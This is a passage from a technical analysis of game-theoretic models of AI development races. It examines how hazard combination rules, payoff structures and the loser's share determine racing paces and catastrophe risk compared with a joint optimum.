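total risk = 1 − [1/(1 + cx)]^N.

The total is still 9% for one developer, but 25% for three and 38% for five. No developer works faster or less carefully than before. The extra risk comes entirely from developers that continue after another developer has won.

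The rivals might also stop some time after the first success. Consider the case of five developers, with c equal to one year and each developer's pace equal to 0.1 successes a year, so cx is again 0.1. Each rival stops when it succeeds or when a fixed time has passed since the first success, whichever comes first. The total risk is 15% if that time is two years and 22% if it is five.

Gan counts each lab's hazard up to its own arrival, even if another lab arrives first. The product rule of Jensen and colleagues also includes the losers' full risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when the last firm stops advancing.

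A rule that ends exposure at the first success makes sense only if the other developers no longer pose a risk after that point. The winner might be able to force them to stop, or its system might protect the world from their mistakes. Otherwise the rule fits a commercial race badly, since companies beaten to a product often build their own later.

### The splitting test

We can check a combination rule by splitting one developer into two on paper, each working at half the pace, and recalculating the total risk. The total should stay the same if the work itself has not changed. If the total changes, there should be a physical reason.

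Adding the developers' hazards works for laboratory accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of about one accidental infection with a dangerous pathogen for every 100 person-years of work in high-security biology laboratories. At that rate, two laboratories with 50 workers each would have as many infections on average as one with 100. The same is true when hazard is proportional to pace, since two developers each working at pace x/2 have a combined hazard rate of c·x, the same as one developer at pace x.

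In the worked model, splitting one developer into two lowers the total hazard rate because each developer's hazard depends on the square of its pace. One developer at pace x has a hazard rate of c·x², while two at pace x/2 have a combined rate of c·x²/2. Their combined success rate is still x, so with cx = 1, the split lowers the chance that catastrophe comes first from 50% to 33%. This reduction is reasonable if the danger comes from haste within an organization and the two new teams have more time for tests, but not if the same people do the same work under two company names.

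A modeler could instead square the developers' combined pace. Splitting a developer then has no effect on the total. But the number of developers no longer cancels out of the worked model, even if the first success ends the race. With N developers at a common pace, the chance of catastrophe becomes

N·cx / (1 + N·cx),

which at cx = 0.1 is 9% for one developer, 23% for three and 33% for five. This version fits a danger that comes from the whole field moving faster than safety research or public institutions can follow. The original fits a danger that comes from haste inside each developer. So the earlier result that extra developers at the same pace add no risk depends on where the haste does its damage, as well as on when exposure ends.

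The product rule can also overstate the total risk. The model of Jensen and colleagues has a borderline case in which halving a player's spending on both performance and safety leaves its risk of disaster unchanged. In that case, splitting a player with a 10% risk creates two players with a 10% risk each, and the total rises to 19%. The increase makes sense if each half builds a complete system that can fail separately, but not if the two halves are still building one system together.

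Dividing one lab's computing power equally between two labs lowers total risk under one of Gan's two ways of scaling and raises it under the other. Suppose the original lab has a 75% risk at full speed and takes 18 months to complete the dangerous period. After the split, each lab takes about 22 months. Safety knowledge in this model does not depend on a lab's total computing power, so each lab learns as fast as the original did and has more time to learn. Each lab's cumulative hazard is about 1.08, compared with 1.39 for the original. Dividing the sum of the two labs' hazards by the number of labs gives a total risk of 66%, while counting both hazards in full gives 88%. The slower progress is a physical reason for the risk to fall, but the 66% figure ignores that there are now two frontiers, each of which could cause a catastrophe.

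The test also applies in reverse to a proposal to merge developers into one project. With the worked model's squared hazard, merging two equal developers without slowing their combined work doubles their total hazard rate. If each existing system instead poses a constant hazard, and the merged project keeps only one system, the merger halves the total rate.

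## Putting survival into each developer's payoff

A developer chooses its pace by comparing expected payoffs, so danger affects its choice only through the payoff. Two models with the same total hazard can therefore predict very different races if a catastrophe reduces developers' payoffs more in one model than in the other.

### A final stake or a stream of profits

In Gan's model, each lab collects everything at the end. Its payoff is

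e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Π·p + B).

H is the cumulative hazard across all labs, T is the lab's own arrival date, and r is the discount rate. B is what the lab is worth if it survives without the prize, Π is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. In the baseline the prize is three times B, so a winner ends up with 4B and a loser with B. The loser's share, which is the loser's payoff divided by the winner's, is therefore a quarter. With three evenly matched labs, a 75% chance of catastrophe and an 18-month wait, each lab's payoff is 0.25 × 0.956 × 2B, or about 0.48B.

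In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms earn profits all along, and the payoff adds up

e^(−rt) · e^(−H(t)) · (profit at date t)

over all dates t, where H(t) is the hazard accumulated by then. Profits that arrive before a catastrophe still count.

The timing of the danger affects the value of a stream of profits but not the value of a final stake. Suppose a firm earns 1 a year forever and discounts at 5%, which makes the stream worth 20. A single 50% risk of catastrophe today cuts that to 10. The same risk ten years from now leaves about 14, because the firm has already collected ten years of profit. If a final stake arrives after year ten, the risk halves its expected value whether it comes today or in ten years.

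If the hazard rate is a constant λ and the discount rate is r, the discount factor and the survival probability multiply to e^(−(r+λ)t), so the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. A steady profit of 1 a year is then worth 1/(r + λ). With a discount rate of 5% and a hazard rate of 10% a year, the effective discount rate is 15%, and the profit stream is worth 6.7 instead of the 20 it would be worth without the hazard.

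An example in *Racing to Ruin* shows how strong this can be. Fudenberg and Koh set the discount rate at 0.1 and the hazard rate at 1 while either firm is still advancing. If both firms stop now, each firm's future is worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, the multiple falls to 1.18, even though their profits grow along the way. If one firm stops while its rival races forever, the multiple for the firm that stops is only 0.74, because it still faces the hazard its rival creates and the rival's progress reduces its profits.

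When the hazard changes over time, there is no single rate to add to the discount rate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing firms the same payoff as the changing one. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 3.2 for each unit of time spent racing, and the effective hazard is 0.9. It is that low because the firms discount future profits heavily, so most of the profits that matter to them come before the hazard is high.

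### The payoff in the worked model

The worked model has a final prize but a random finishing date. Developer i's payoff is

(xᵢ + 0.5 × rivals' total pace) / (r + total pace + total hazard rate).

The numerator is the rate at which prizes reach the developer. The developer wins the full prize at rate xᵢ and receives the loser's share of 0.5 at a rate equal to its rivals' combined pace.

The denominator is the total rate at which developers succeed or cause a catastrophe, plus the discount rate. Success and catastrophe end the race, while discounting reduces its value over time. The chance that the race is still running at date t, times the discount factor for that date, is e to the power of minus the denominator times t. Integrating this over all dates gives 1 divided by the denominator.

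With three developers at pace 0.25, c equal to one year and r at 5% a year, the numerator is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The denominator is 0.05 + 0.75 + 0.1875 = 0.9875, so each developer's payoff is 0.506. The same number comes from multiplying three familiar quantities:

- the average prize when someone succeeds, 0.667
- the chance that success comes before catastrophe, 0.8
- the discount for waiting, 0.949

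### The danger a developer leaves out

Suppose one of these developers adds 0.01 a year to the total hazard rate. Its own payoff falls by about 1%, from 0.506 to 0.501, and its two rivals' payoffs fall by the same amount. The developer weighs only its own loss, which is a third of their combined loss. The other two thirds are the hazard externality, not counting losses to anyone outside the race.

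Each developer counts a share of the damage equal to its own payoff divided by the total payoff. In the uneven race from earlier, with one developer at pace 1 and two at 0.25, the fast developer creates 89% of the hazard and has 42% of the total payoff. It therefore counts 42% of the damage, more than an equal one-third share, because it has more to lose than either of the others.

Gan's labs behave the same way. Even if arriving early did not improve a lab's chance at the prize, the lab would still want to arrive sooner because discounting lowers its payoff by 0.25% for each month of delay. Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it removed at least 0.25% of cumulative hazard. A lab acting alone with two rivals would require at least 0.75%, because two thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals.

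Gan also defines a version of the payoff without the externality. He multiplies the lab's own hazard by the number of labs wherever it appears in that lab's payoff, and leaves the rivals' hazard unchanged. No real developer has this payoff, but a modeler can rerun the race with it to see how much of the speed came from the externality.

### Rivals' danger as a reason to hurry

In the worked model, a developer has reason to speed up when its rivals become more dangerous.

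U is a developer's payoff while the race is still on. If the developer wins, it gains 1 − U, because it receives the prize, worth 1, but gives up the rest of the race, worth U. It loses U in a catastrophe. It should therefore accept up to (1 − U)/U percentage points of extra hazard for each percentage point it adds to its own success rate.

With all three developers at pace 0.25, U is 0.506 and the developer accepts 0.98 points. If its rivals' work were harmless, U would be 0.58 and it would accept only 0.73. If its rivals' combined hazard rate were 1 a year, U would be 0.27 and it would accept 2.73. Dangerous rivals make the race worth less to the developer, so it gains more by ending the race and loses less if its own work causes a catastrophe. When U is 0.27, the developer would prefer even a rival's victory, worth 0.5, to continuing the race.

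This depends on success ending the danger. In Gan's model, the danger from the other labs continues after one lab succeeds, so it multiplies that lab's payoff by the same factor whatever the lab does. If one pace would give the lab a payoff of 1 and another 1.1, and the rivals have a 50% chance of destroying everything, the payoffs become 0.5 and 0.55, so the best pace doesn't change.

### What a disaster and a rival's victory are worth

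In the worked model, a catastrophe is worth 0. Jensen and colleagues add a cost. In their version with independent risks, a player's payoff is

σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − (spending on computing power),

where σ is the chance that no player causes a disaster, q is the player's chance of winning and d is what a disaster costs it beyond the lost prize. Losers receive nothing. A one-point rise in σ is worth q + d points to the player. For a player with a 5% chance of winning, that is 0.05 if d is zero and 1.05 if d is 1. Without the extra cost, a player that is nearly sure to lose has almost no reason to care about safety.

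The other choice is how much a developer minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues value a team's own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

Their simplest case, in which no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, shows what enmity does. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/μ, where μ is the size of the range from which the teams' capabilities come. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s·e. But the team wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now bears more risk. The gain and the cost balance at

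s = μ / (e·n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1, 33% at 0.75 and zero at 0.5. These figures assume winner-only risk, so they don't carry over to the worked model, but the direction does:

| Change to the worked model, all at pace 0.25 | Payoff | Extra hazard accepted per extra point of success rate |
|---|---|---|
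| None (loser's share 0.5, disaster worth 0) | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Loser receives nothing | 0.25 | 2.95 |
| Loser receives as much as the winner | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Disaster costs 1 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Disaster costs 10 | −1.39 | 0.28 |

At pace 0.25, speeding up slightly adds half a point of hazard for each point it adds to the success rate. A developer wants to speed up if it accepts more hazard than that per point of success rate, and to slow down if it accepts less. So a loss from disaster equal to the prize is slightly too small to make a developer slow down at this pace.

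As the loss from a catastrophe grows, the last column levels off at 0.23 instead of falling to zero. This is because a developer that cares only about avoiding a catastrophe still wants the race to end before a rival causes one.

Enmity and disaster cost both determine where losing falls between winning and disaster, which is what matters for the players' choices. Jensen and colleagues set the payoffs at 1 for winning, 0 for losing and −d for a disaster. With d = 1, adding 1 to all three and halving them gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which is the payoff scale of the worked model. This rescaling also halves the spending term and leaves the players' choices unchanged. A paper in which losers get nothing may therefore describe a milder rivalry than one in which they get a quarter of the prize.

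Bova and colleagues point out that giving every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster also assumes that the disaster hits them all equally. Jensen and colleagues let d differ between players, which seems more realistic when, for example, one developer is a startup and another is a state.

### Income without winning, and losses to everyone else

If all the developers in the worked model stop for good, they get nothing, because nobody ever wins the prize. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* keep earning from the technology they already have, which can make stopping worthwhile. Suppose each developer in the worked model also earns a steady income from existing products until someone succeeds or a catastrophe happens. Each developer is then better off if they all stop for good than if they all race at pace 0.25, provided that its yearly income is above about 2.7% of the prize.

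Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' payoff. When a lab moves computing power from research to customers, the sales don't raise its payoff, so his labs may have less reason to slow down than real ones would.

Fudenberg and Koh connect the zero point to economists' work on the value of life, in which the risk of death that people accept for higher consumption depends on how good their life is compared with being dead. Likewise, adding a constant to the payoff from every outcome except catastrophe changes the developers' choices, so a modeler can't pick the zero for convenience.

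These payoffs also usually leave out the public. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and note that firms which also counted social losses would find it easier to hold back. If a catastrophe costs the public 100 times the prize, each developer in the worked model counts about 0.5% of the total loss from any hazard it adds. If it also counted even 1% of the public's loss, its disaster cost would be 1, and the hazard it accepts would fall from 0.98 points to 0.52. A full public payoff would also include the public's gains from a safe success, which could favor a faster pace.

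### When the catastrophe drops out of the comparison

A larger catastrophe sounds like a stronger reason for caution. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race between two sides to deploy AGI it may be no reason at all. The side that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower:

leader's payoff = (1 − f)·p·V − (1 − p)·K − I

follower's payoff = f·p·V − (1 − p)·K

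V is the value of the technology, p is the chance that the deployment is safe, and f is the follower's share of the value. K is each side's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deploying. The payoffs from leading and following contain the same catastrophe term, so it cancels when a side compares them. Leading is therefore better whenever V is above I / [(1 − 2f)·p], however large K is.

With p = 80%, K = 100, I = 10 and f = 0, a side prefers to lead once V exceeds 12.5. At V = 25, leading has an expected payoff of −10 and following has −20, so the side deploys even though it expects a loss. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". If K doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 62.5.

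The algebra is right, but the result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that if one side waits, the other deploys. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the alternative to −10 would be 0, and K would matter a great deal. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where holding fire preserves the peace and the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two sides choose before the race whether to cooperate. In that model, the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable.

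Tan's model also has winner-only risk, meaning the first deployment creates all the danger and the follower adds none. Under every-developer risk, each side's deployment adds to the danger from its rival's. If the rival will deploy anyway and each deployment has an independent 20% risk, joining in raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. With K at 100, the added risk lowers the side's expected payoff by 16, and this loss grows with K.

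Both sides must also be equally safe. If a side puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, it believes that leading reduces the risk by 10 percentage points. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With K at 100, the premium is worth 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deploying, and a bigger catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry. A side that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to wait, but each side could easily believe it is the safer one.

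This also requires that developers learn nothing about safety while they wait. In Tan's model, p rises with the time spent on safety research, but the model compares leading and following at a single date, with a single value of p.

Tan assumes that both sides lose the same amount in a catastrophe, which is stronger than necessary. Each side compares only its own two payoffs, so the cancellation works as long as each side's loss doesn't depend on who caused the catastrophe. A penalty that fell only on the deployer would prevent the cancellation.

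### Checking a payoff formula

The simplest test of a payoff function is to raise the hazard and change nothing else. The payoff should fall. If it rises, the usual cause is a negative number multiplied by the chance of survival. Suppose a modeler subtracts research costs of 0.7 from an expected prize of 0.5 and multiplies the result, −0.2, by the chance of survival. The payoff rises from −0.18 at 90% survival to −0.10 at 50%. But the developer pays for its research whether or not a catastrophe follows, so only the prize should be multiplied by the chance of survival. With that correction, the payoff falls from −0.25 to −0.45.

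A payoff that rises with danger sometimes follows from the assumptions. If enmity is above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues mention but set aside, a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success and gains when the rival becomes less safe. A modeler who didn't intend the payoff to rise with danger should recheck its zero point.

Extreme values also help check the model. With no hazard and no discounting, the worked model should give each of three equal developers the average prize, and it does (0.5/0.75 = 0.667). A common mistake is to multiply the worked model's payoff by the chance of survival, which the payoff's denominator already accounts for. At pace 0.25, this would wrongly reduce the payoff from 0.506 to 0.405.

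The total value of a stream of profits can also be infinite. If profits grow at 6% a year and the discount rate is 5%, the total is infinite in a safe future, but a hazard of 2% a year makes it finite and hides the problem. Fudenberg and Koh rule out an infinite total for two firms that are level in the race by assuming that the discount rate exceeds the growth of profits when both race.

Tan writes the size of the suicide region as the lower limit minus the upper one and states that it grows with the cost of catastrophe. The region does grow, but its size should be the upper limit minus the lower one. In the example above, doubling K widens the region from 25 to 50, whereas Tan's formula gives −25 and then −50.

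## Solving for the racing pace and comparing it with a joint choice

In a racing equilibrium between identical developers, each developer's pace is its best choice when the others choose the same pace. We find this pace in the worked model by calculating one developer's best pace for any given pace of its rivals, then looking for a pace at which the two are equal. From here on the discount rate is 3% a year, which matches Gan's 0.25% a month. The danger parameter c is still one year, and a loser still receives 0.5.

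### One developer's best pace

When developer i speeds up slightly, the numerator of its payoff grows at rate 1, because it wins the prize sooner. The denominator grows at rate 1 + 2cxᵢ, where the 1 is the extra chance of success and 2cxᵢ is the extra hazard. A fraction stops rising when the ratio of these two rates equals the fraction itself, so at the best pace

U = 1 / (1 + 2cxᵢ).

This is the developer's first-order condition, which is equivalent to (1 − U)/U = 2cxᵢ. The left side is the extra hazard the developer will accept per unit of success rate, and the right side is the extra hazard it creates per unit.

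A first-order condition can hold at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. Here the slope of the payoff has the same sign as

denominator − numerator × (1 + 2cxᵢ).

As xᵢ rises, the growth of the denominator cancels the growth of the numerator, and the expression falls at a rate of 2c times the numerator. It starts positive and eventually turns negative, so it crosses zero once and the payoff has a single peak.

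The published models get this property in different ways. Reinganum uses quadratic research costs, which make each firm's objective strictly concave. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the proportional gain in profit, minus the hazard, falls as a firm advances, so a firm whose rival has stopped has only one best stopping point.

With two rivals at pace y, the third developer's best pace in the worked model is

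√(3y² + y + r) − y.

If both rivals work at a pace of 0.1, a developer's best reply is 0.3. Moving from 0.1 to 0.3 raises its own payoff from 0.56 to 0.63 but lowers each rival's by more, from 0.56 to 0.47.

If all three now work at 0.3, the best reply is 0.47. Repeating the calculation gives 0.61, then 0.72, and the values converge to 1.03. Jensen and colleagues solve their model similarly, updating every player's choice until the choices stop changing. These steps are a way to compute the equilibrium, not a forecast of how a real race would speed up.

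### Setting the paces equal

The equilibrium can also be found directly. When all N developers work at pace x, each has a payoff of

U = [(N + 1)/2]·x / (r + Nx + N·c·x²).

Setting this equal to 1/(1 + 2cx) and simplifying gives

c·x² − [(N − 1)/2]·x − r = 0.

Without discounting, the solution is cx = (N − 1)/2. The chance that catastrophe comes before success is cx/(1 + cx), which becomes

(N − 1) / (N + 1).

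Without discounting, the risk of catastrophe is 33% for two developers, 50% for three and 67% for five. With three developers and a discount rate of 3% a year, the racing pace is 1.03 and the risk is 51%. Discounting makes little difference because the race lasts only about two months on average.

The danger parameter c does not appear in the formula for risk. If the technology becomes half as dangerous at every pace, developers who don't discount work twice as fast and the risk stays the same. With a discount rate of 3% a year, halving c lowers the risk only from 50.7% to 50.4%. A safety improvement that would greatly reduce risk at a fixed pace can therefore have almost no effect once developers change their pace in response.

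### The joint optimum

To find the joint optimum, we choose one pace for everybody and maximize the total payoff. The total is N times the payoff above, and it peaks where

N·c·x² = r, so x = √(r / (N·c)).

The left side of the first equation is the total hazard rate. Developers who choose their pace together speed up until their combined hazard is 3% a year, the same as the discount rate. For three developers, this gives a pace of 0.10 and a risk of 9%. Each developer's payoff is 0.56, compared with 0.33 when they race.

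| Developers | Racing pace | Racing risk | Joint pace | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 15% | 0.17 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 36% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 51% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 67% | 0.08 | 7% |

Adding developers makes the race more dangerous but the joint choice slightly safer. The joint choice becomes safer because each developer's hazard grows with the square of its pace, as in the splitting test. For the same reason, equal paces are the best joint plan in this model, since any unequal split of the same total pace would create more hazard.

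When developers choose their pace jointly, discounting the future is their only reason to hurry. Without discounting, no joint pace is best, because a slower one is always better.

Both solutions start from the same payoff formula, so it is easy to compute the wrong one. To find the racing pace, the modeler must differentiate with the rivals' paces held fixed, and only then set all the paces equal. Setting them equal before differentiating gives the joint optimum, 0.10. No developer choosing alone would stay at that pace, because its best reply to rivals at 0.10 is 0.3.

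### How the loser's share changes the race

The loser's share has no effect on the joint optimum. A higher share makes a success worth more to the developers as a group, but it multiplies their total payoff by the same factor at every pace, so the best common pace stays the same. The effect on the racing pace is very large. For three developers at the same discount rate:

| Loser's share | Racing pace | Risk |
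|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite pace | – |
| 0.25 | No finite pace | – |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 9% |

When losers get nothing, a developer's best reply to two rivals at pace y is √(r + 2y + 2y²). This is always higher than y, so the three developers never settle on a common pace. The best reply is 2.0 when the rivals' pace is 1, and 14.8 when it is 10.

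A finite racing pace exists only if the loser's share is above (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)), where N is the number of developers. This threshold is zero for two developers, a quarter for three and three eighths for five. It rises toward one half as more developers join but stays below it, so the worked model's share of 0.5 gives a finite pace for any number of them. Gan's model has three labs and a loser's share of exactly a quarter. The worked model has no equilibrium at those values, but Gan's does because its hazard and contest take different forms and because no lab can put more than 95% of its computing power into research.

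Competitors in a winner-take-all race can settle on a finite pace when speed has a private cost. In Doraszelski's patent race, two firms settle on a finite effort even if the loser gets nothing. The cost of effort rises with the square of effort, as the hazard does in the worked model, but each firm pays its own cost in full however fast its rival works. In the worked model, faster rivals make the race less valuable, so a developer has less to lose by adding danger of its own. Losers in Jensen and colleagues' model also receive nothing, but the players have to pay for their computing power.

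At the other extreme, losers receive the full prize and the racing pace equals the joint optimum. The hazard externality remains, since each of three developers still bears only a third of the damage it causes. But each also receives only a third of the benefit of its own success, with the rest going to its rivals, and this second distortion cancels the first.

The same reasoning works for any loser's share. At a developer's best pace, the gain from a slightly higher chance of winning exactly offsets the expected loss from the extra hazard. A rival faces the same extra hazard but gets the loser's share instead of the full prize when the developer wins, so the extra speed makes the rival worse off in proportion to 1 minus the loser's share. Whenever the loser's share is below 1, the developers therefore race faster than is best for them jointly.

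This differs from Doraszelski's result that firms work too slowly when losing is worth more than continuing the race. In the worked model, at a racing pace of 1.03, losing is worth 0.5 and continuing only 0.33, yet the developers are going much too fast. Each would benefit from a rival winning soon, but the danger the rival adds outweighs that benefit.

The private cost of effort also explains why Doraszelski's firms work too little when their payoffs are equal, since each pays for research that benefits both. In one of his examples, effort reaches the best level when the winner receives 0.158 and the loser 0.073, or 46% as much. In the worked model, the loser must receive as much as the winner for effort to reach the best level.

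### Gan's hurdles for a month of delay

Gan describes each kind of race by a hurdle. This is the value that a month of delay must have, in cumulative hazard avoided, before the labs accept it. Two numbers describe the contest. The contest sensitivity, κ, sets the factor e^κ by which each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival. The prize share, π, is the part of the labs' combined final value that depends on who wins:

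π = Π / (Π + N·B),

where Π is again the prize and B is what each lab keeps in any case. In the baseline κ is 0.075 a month, so a month's lead improves the odds by about 8%. With three labs and Π = 3B, π is one half.

To derive the racing hurdle, consider one of three evenly matched labs and let it arrive a month earlier. Its payoff changes in three ways:

- It discounts its final stake for one month less, which adds r, or 0.25%.
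- Its chance of winning rises by κ × (1/3) × (2/3), or 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, that is worth 0.05B. The lab's expected stake is 2B, so the gain is 2.5%. In general it is κ(N − 1)π/N.
- The industry's cumulative hazard rises by V/N, where V is the value of a month and each lab contributes one Nth of the hazard. The payoff falls by the same percentage.

The lab stops speeding up when the loss equals the gains:

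V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With the baseline numbers, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If arriving early doesn't affect who wins, κ is zero and the hurdle is Nr, or 0.75%. If the labs choose one research share together, no lab's odds of winning change and they count the whole hazard, so their hurdle is r, or 0.25%.

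| Who chooses, and what counts | Gain from arriving a month earlier | Part of the added hazard counted | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs together | 0.25% | All | 0.25% |
| Each lab alone, no speed contest | 0.25% | One third | 0.75% |
| Each lab alone, with a speed contest but no hazard externality | 2.75% | All | 2.75% |
| Each lab alone, with both | 2.75% | One third | 8.3% |

The hurdle is the gain divided by the part of the hazard that the labs count. The contest multiplies the gain by 11, and the externality triples the result. Together they multiply the hurdle by 33, which is a much larger increase than the sum of their separate effects.

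A higher hurdle speeds up the race only if the value of a month rises with the research share. This condition holds in Gan's baseline, where labs put 0.06% of their computing power into research when they choose together, and development takes 69 months. The share rises to 0.33% and the time falls to 55 months when they choose alone without a speed contest. When they race, the share is 50% and development takes 18 months.

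The effect of adding labs depends on how the model combines their hazards. When Gan divides the industry hazard by N, the racing hurdle is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If each lab has a fixed hazard, his formula gives 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The hurdle stops rising after three labs because an extra lab no longer reduces the fraction of its own hazard that each lab counts, and the prize becomes too small a share of the industry's value to raise the hurdle further.

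In Gan's model, labs still go too fast without a speed contest, with a hurdle of 0.75% instead of 0.25%. In the worked model, removing the difference between winning and losing was enough to bring the developers to the joint optimum. The results differ because the first success in the worked model benefits every developer at once, so one developer's speed has a benefit for its rivals that can offset the danger to them. In Gan's model, each lab has to wait for its own arrival. If one lab arrives a month sooner, its rivals get nothing sooner and still face the extra hazard.

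His open-source version, in which all labs share a single frontier, confirms this. Each lab's research brings every lab's arrival forward, so the hurdle falls to r without any agreement between the labs.

### Checking the solution

The formulas above assume that a solution to the first-order condition is the developer's best choice. This assumption fails in Gan's model when he shortens the dangerous period at full speed from 18 months to nine. The value of a month of delay then peaks at a research share of 16% and falls beyond that. He can still choose κ so that the racing condition holds at 50%, but 50% is worse for the lab than any nearby share. If the lab speeds up a little, a month of delay becomes less valuable, so it wants to speed up more, and likewise if it slows down a little, it wants to slow down more. The lab's best choice is either almost no research or the 95% limit.

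The worked model has the same problem if hazard rises less than in proportion to pace, because any solution to the first-order condition is then a minimum. It is therefore worth computing the payoff for all possible paces, holding the rivals' paces at the proposed solution.

A developer's best pace may also be the highest that the model allows. With four labs, the value of a month never reaches Gan's racing hurdle of 10.6%, so every lab goes to the maximum of 95%. The value of a month is still below the hurdle there, so small changes in the prize or the discount rate don't affect the pace. The limit hides their influence, so a modeler could easily conclude that they don't matter.

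The maximum pace allowed in the model can also determine the risk. In the worked model with a loser's share of zero, a maximum of 2 gives a risk of 67% and a maximum of 4 gives 80%. Both figures reflect the maximum that the modeler picked and nothing else about the race. Modelers can check for this problem by changing the maximum and solving again. Reinganum avoids it by assuming that the maximum effort is high enough for her solution to hold.

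There may also be more than one equilibrium. The worked model has only one in which developers choose definite paces. If X is the total pace, every developer's first-order condition requires

(X + xᵢ)(1 + 2cxᵢ)/2

to equal the same denominator. The expression rises with xᵢ, so two developers can't satisfy the condition at different paces. The equation for a common pace has only one positive solution.

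Most of the larger models aren't guaranteed to have only one equilibrium. Gan checks his equilibria by searching for better replies, which doesn't prove that they are the only ones. When he halves the yield of safety research, his search finds no equilibrium with equal research shares. Jensen and colleagues report that their model rarely has several equilibria unless payoffs jump, but their method isn't guaranteed to find any equilibrium, and they verify their claims only at a finite number of parameter values. Starting the search from very different paces helps guard against missing other equilibria.

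In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, racing forever and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria for two firms that start level at the safety threshold. In one example, keeping pace is worth 0.40 times a firm's current profit rate and racing is worth 0.34 times. An equilibrium search that starts with both firms racing would stay there and miss the outcome both prefer.

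In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead find limits that hold in every equilibrium. The technology always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and never beyond the point where a firm would stop even if it thought its rival was about to stand still. In one example with two firms selling the same product, those limits are 0.51 and 0.59 units of technology, so the technology gets about equally far in every equilibrium.

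In the worked model, the joint optimum is the best outcome for society only if society discounts at the same rate as the developers and a catastrophe does no harm beyond the loss of the technology's benefits. Suppose instead that a catastrophe does the public ten times as much harm as a success is worth to the three developers together. The pace that maximizes everyone's total payoff then falls from 0.10 to 0.022, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 9% to 2%. If a success is also worth ten times as much to society as to the developers, the best pace is 0.066 and the risk is 6%.

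Both paces are below the joint optimum, although a very impatient society could prefer a faster pace. With no extra loss from catastrophe and a discount rate of 10% a year, the best pace is 0.18 and the risk is 15%. Society's benefit from a success can also be smaller than the developers'. Doraszelski gives the example of firms that surround an invention with patents to block their rivals. If the public also suffers an extra loss from catastrophe, a smaller benefit from success makes the best pace even slower.

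## Testing how much depends on counting every developer's risk

To find out how much every-developer risk matters, we can switch it off in the worked model, leave everything else alone, and solve again.

### Letting only the winner's system fail

Each developer still finishes at a rate equal to its pace, and the first to finish wins. A catastrophe can happen only after the race ends, when the winner's system causes one with probability cx/(1 + cx), where x is the winner's pace. A loser still receives 0.5 if the winner's system is safe, and there is no discounting. If all developers choose the same pace x, the risk is the same as in the original version, so any difference in the results comes from the paces they choose.

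Suppose that N developers work at a common pace with risk R, and one of them speeds up by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by (N − 1)/N² percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth an extra 0.5 if the system is safe, so the gain is proportional to

0.5 × (1 − R) × (N − 1)/N².

The developer's own system also becomes more dangerous, with a chance of failure R × (1 − R) percentage points higher. This matters only when the developer wins, which happens in one race out of N, and a failure then costs it the full prize of 1. The cost is therefore proportional to R × (1 − R)/N. The gain and the cost balance at

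R = (N − 1)/(2N).

With c equal to one year:

| Developers | Racing pace, winner-only risk | Risk | Racing pace, every-developer risk | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 25% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 40% | 2 | 67% |

Under winner-only risk, the risk stays below 50% however many developers join. Under every-developer risk, it approaches 100%.

The difference comes from what a developer loses when its extra danger causes a catastrophe. If three developers are at a pace of 0.5 and one speeds up by 1%, total risk rises by 0.07 percentage points under either assumption. With winner-only risk, the extra catastrophes all happen in races that the developer has just won, so it loses a prize of 1 each time. With every-developer risk, some also cut short races that a rival would have won, so the developer loses only 0.67 on average. Because it loses less from its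 own danger under every-developer risk, it accepts more of it.

The choice of assumption matters most when losers receive little. If they receive nothing, three developers settle at a pace of 2 and a risk of 67% under winner-only risk, but have no finite racing pace under every-developer risk. With a loser's share of 0.4, the risk is 40% under winner-only risk and 67% under every-developer risk. With a share of 0.75, the assumption makes little difference, with risks of 17% and 20%.

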